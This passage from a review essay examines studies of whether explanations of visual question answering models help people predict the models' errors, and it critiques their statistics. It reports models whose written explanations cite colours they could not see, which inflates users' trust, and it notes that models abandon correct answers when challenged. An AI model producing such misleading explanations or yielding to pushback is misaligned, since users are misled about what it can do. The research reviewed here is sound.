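The studies also tested significance differently. Chandrasekaran and colleagues checked whether confidence intervals overlapped, which is a strict test because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. Alipour and colleagues used a chi-squared test that treats every trial as independent, which is too lenient because the control group's 4,124 trials came from only 15 people. But those 15 people averaged 275 trials each, while people who saw every explanation averaged 56. If practice helps, this should have favoured the control group.

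People who saw every explanation did no better than the other explanation groups. In interviews, some said there was too much to take in, and some were confused when explanations conflicted.

Before predicting whether the model was right, participants also rated how helpful each explanation was. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the model was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. Alipour and colleagues take the ratings as support for their explanations, but the same pattern could appear even if the explanations contained no information. Suppose people predict "right" 80% of the time after an explanation they like and 50% of the time after one they don't. After explanations they like, their accuracy will be 80% when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong. After the others, it will be 50% in both cases. A high rating may therefore mean only that the explanation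 made the model look competent.

### Redrawing the attention map

One of the six groups used what Alipour and colleagues call active attention, which lets people experiment on the model:

1. The user sees the picture, the question and the model's attention map, and predicts whether the model will be right.
2. The user sees the model's answer.
3. The user draws a new attention map, either to correct a wrong answer or to change a right one.
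4. The model answers again using the new map, and the user makes a prediction about this second answer too.

People in this group were more confident in their first predictions than people in the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average. They got better at predicting the second answer as the session went on. Alipour and colleagues suggest that one round of drawing was not enough, and that the map affects how the model uses the image but not how it uses the question.

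The drawing also took time, so people in this group averaged 68 trials each, compared with 122 for people who saw ordinary attention maps. Comparing the groups after the same number of trials would show whether having less practice explains their lower accuracy. Less practice would not explain their higher confidence, which is more worrying in a tool meant to help people notice errors.

### Marking where the model may go wrong

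Ray and colleagues looked for the reason attention maps hadn't helped and found that people expected a right answer when the map covered the relevant part of the picture. In one example, the map highlighted a dump truck, but the model called it a pickup. The maps matched human attention about equally well for right and wrong answers, so judging them this way didn't help people spot mistakes.

To address this, they trained a second network to predict whether the VQA model would fail, using the image, the question, the attention weights and the model's scores for each answer. They then produced an error map by applying Grad-CAM to this network's failure prediction. In the truck example, the error map also covers the truck, as a warning that the model may have misread it.

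Online workers predicted whether the VQA model would be right, with these results:

| Explanation | All answers | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Attention map chosen for helpfulness, with error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Map trained to imitate human attention, with error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

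The table shows an improvement of about 3 points, although the paper's summary reports 30%. In the third row, users' accuracy rose 11 points on the model's mistakes but fell 4.5 points on its right answers, so these users had partly just become more doubtful. The last row is better evidence, because accuracy rose on both mistakes and right answers. If every judgement were independent, a difference as large as that between 57.18% and 60.13% would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The true probability is higher because five workers judged each question.

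It is unclear how much of the gain came from the error maps, because both groups that saw them also had new attention maps.

A simple "probably wrong" warning might have worked better than an error map. The second network was about 70% accurate at predicting failures, so the warning might have brought users' accuracy close to that. An error map would be worth showing only if it gave people more information, such as which object the VQA model had misread. Even then, it would explain the second network rather than the VQA model.

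Ray and colleagues state that they measured helpfulness, not faithfulness, and they show that the two can differ greatly. They invented a map that highlights the centre of the picture when the second network predicts success and random places when it predicts failure. This map scored 14.51 on their automatic measure of helpfulness, compared with 7.71 for their best real combination.

### Learning from edited pictures

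Counterfactual images can also serve as practice examples. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) removed part of a picture, filled the gap with matching background and showed people how the model's answer changed. Each person saw one edit to an area of high attention and one to an area of low attention.

In the easier of two tasks, people predicted whether the model's answer would change after a third edit to the same picture. Accuracy was 66.98% with the examples and 61.30% without them. The examples may have mainly shown how easily this one answer changed, which does not necessarily indicate much about the model in general.

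The harder task used a new, unedited picture with the same question, and people predicted whether the model would be right. The last column averages the two before it, so that someone who always predicts "right" scores 50%.

| Examples shown | Model right | Model wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42% | 45.60% | 58.01% |
| Random pictures with random questions | 78.26% | 46.30% | 62.28% |
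| Edits guided by the model's attention | 77.16% | 42.81% | 59.98% |
| Edits guided by human attention maps | 73.14% | 54.48% | 63.81% |
| Real pictures with a different answer | 85.88% | 43.84% | 64.86% |

Random examples account for most of the improvement, which fits the 2018 finding that people learn from watching a model work. Edits guided by human maps added only 1.5 points. A difference of that size would have a p-value of about 0.08 even if all the predictions were independent, so it may be due to chance. The edits also repeated the question people were about to be tested on, while the random examples used other questions, so random pictures with the same question would have been a fairer control.

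Edits guided by the model's own attention did worse than random examples. This matters in practice because most pictures don't come with human attention maps. Alipour and colleagues conclude that automating the edits needs more research.

People shown the real pictures did best, but they seem to have had different test questions from the other groups. The model answered 64% of their questions correctly, compared with about 53% in the other groups.

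### Written reasons beside the answer

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) showed 160 participants pictures together with answers from three VQA models, including the one by Park and colleagues. The researchers secretly gave the models greyscale versions of some pictures, and kept only questions that a model answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. Participants always saw the colour version, and half of them also saw the model's written explanation.

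For each answer, people rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. All the ratings rose significantly with explanations, but the colour ratings should have fallen or at least stayed the same if the explanations had revealed the problem. On photographs, the colour rating rose from 1.73 to 2.36 for one model and from 1.71 to 2.25 for another.

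The explanations often named colours that the model could not have detected. When asked what season it was, one model answered "fall" and its explanation mentioned green trees, presumably because trees are usually green. A person looking at the colour picture would see green trees and reasonably conclude that the model could detect their colour too.

The ratings were still low, so people did notice that the answers were wrong. Some of the increase may also be fair, since an explanation can show that a model recognised a shape even though its answer was wrong, but that can't justify the higher ratings for colour. The participants had a hard task, though. Each of them saw answers from several models, in both colour and grey, so nobody could have discovered a consistent fault in one system. A study that showed each person answers from only one colour-blind model would better test whether explanations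 reveal its fault over time.

### Judging an answer without seeing the picture

People who can't see the picture have no such check. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tried to help them with two automatically calculated scores for the explanation.

Visual fidelity is the share of visual details in the explanation that another model confirms:

1. GPT-4o turns each detail into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a clock on the building?"
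2. A vision-language model, by default also GPT-4o, answers each question from the picture.
3. The score is the number of "yes" answers divided by the number of questions.

Despite its name, this score measures whether the explanation is true of the picture, not whether it is faithful to the model.

Contrastiveness is how far the explanation supports the model's answer over the alternatives:

1. GPT-4o hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation, to limit leakage.
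2. It turns each possible answer into a sentence.
3. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, gives the probability that the explanation supports each sentence.
4. The score is the probability for the model's answer divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the answers.

In one example, a model answered that a photograph showed noon when the correct answer was afternoon. It mentioned shadows and a clock, but not the time on the clock. Only half of the details passed the check, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, "afternoon" with 0.72 and "morning" with 0.01, so contrastiveness was

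0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57

Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, a fairly strong warning.

He and colleagues tested the scores on online workers, who saw a question, an answer from LLaVA-1.5 and the model's explanation, but not the picture. The questions came from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice dataset that requires general knowledge, and VizWiz, which contains questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Half of the answers were wrong. Each condition had 30 people, who judged 10 answers each and could reply "unsure". The accuracy figures in the table exclude "unsure" replies.

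| Dataset | Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A-OKVQA | Random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| A-OKVQA | Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| A-OKVQA | Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| A-OKVQA | Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| VizWiz | Nothing | 59.4% | 55.3% | 20.0% |
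| VizWiz | Visual fidelity | 64.7% | 44.7% | 19.3% |
| VizWiz | Visual fidelity, in words | 69.1% | 42.0% | 13.3% |

On A-OKVQA, the product raised accuracy by 11.1 points and cut over-reliance by 15.4 points. But a random score cut over-reliance by 10 points, so most of that reduction may come from showing people any score at all. The random score made people more cautious but not more accurate, so the product's 10.3-point lead over it in accuracy is better evidence for the product.

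The VizWiz results are less certain because no group saw a random score. The standard errors are about 3 points, so the 5.3-point gain from the numerical score could be due to chance. The version in words, which listed details that had passed or failed the check, gave a clearer gain of 9.7 points.

He et al. did not test contrastiveness with people on VizWiz, whose questions have no fixed list of answers. They calculated it by having GPT-4o write plausible wrong answers after seeing the correct one, which a real user wouldn't have. Even then, right and wrong model answers had almost the same average contrastiveness.

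Part of the benefit may come from having a more accurate model check the answers. On a larger sample of A-OKVQA questions, LLaVA-1.5 was right 69.6% of the time and GPT-4o 91.0%. A useful control would be to tell people only whether GPT-4o gave the same answer. Visual fidelity scores also distinguished right answers from wrong when smaller open models did the checking, but people didn't see those scores.

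A follow-up study tested the explanations without showing any scores. People first judged the answer alone, then saw the explanation. Averaged over seven groups with A-OKVQA questions, "unsure" replies fell from 71% to 24%, while accuracy among people who gave a verdict rose only from 59% to 60%.

Studies using only text have also had mixed results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations, which people can't do when they judge a visual question answering model without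 seeing the picture.

### Blind and low-vision users

He and colleagues did not recruit blind people, who may have more experience of judging descriptions of images they can't see. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested 15 blind and low-vision people who already used tools that generate such descriptions. Their system has three vision-language models each describe a picture three times, then shows either all nine descriptions or a summary of where they agree and disagree.

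Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out unreliable claims:

| Shown | Claims reported per picture | Correctly reported, in total | False alarms, in total | Perceived reliability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| Nine descriptions | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Combined description and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

False alarms rose, but more slowly than correct reports. But the almost fivefold increase in reported claims exaggerates the benefit, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one. The share of mistakes that people caught would be a fairer measure.

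When people had several descriptions, the descriptions disagreed on at least 94% of the claims people reported. This method will miss any mistake that all the models make. Chen and colleagues chose difficult pictures, for which lower trust was appropriate. Testing easy pictures would show whether the system also makes people doubt good descriptions.

Interviews suggest other things to measure. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people, who often blamed their own photography when a model made a mistake. One participant checked the model's description of a can against its barcode, and another took three or four photographs from different angles. An explanation for these users should help them tell whether the photograph or the model is at fault, and a study could test this by including both poor photographs and model errors.

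The participants preferred explanations they could question. One liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and have the model correct itself to maroon. But language models often change their answers when people challenge them, even if the first answer was correct. A test of conversational explanations should therefore include challenges to correct answers and count how often the user ends up believing something false.

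People check a model's answers more carefully when more is at stake. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants accepted short answers for everyday tasks, but wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm answers about medication labels and medical reports. One participant trusted the text on packages because they assumed the app would not invent information. A participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a measurement error only because they already knew the subject. An online study with stock pictures and small bonuses can't reproduce these differences.

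A diary study comes closer to everyday use. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) reports one in which 20 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using an app that describes pictures. Each entry recorded the photograph, the description, the conversation and the person's answers to a survey. With records like these, sighted assessors could check each description against its photograph, and researchers could compare how often people believed wrong descriptions with and without an explanation.
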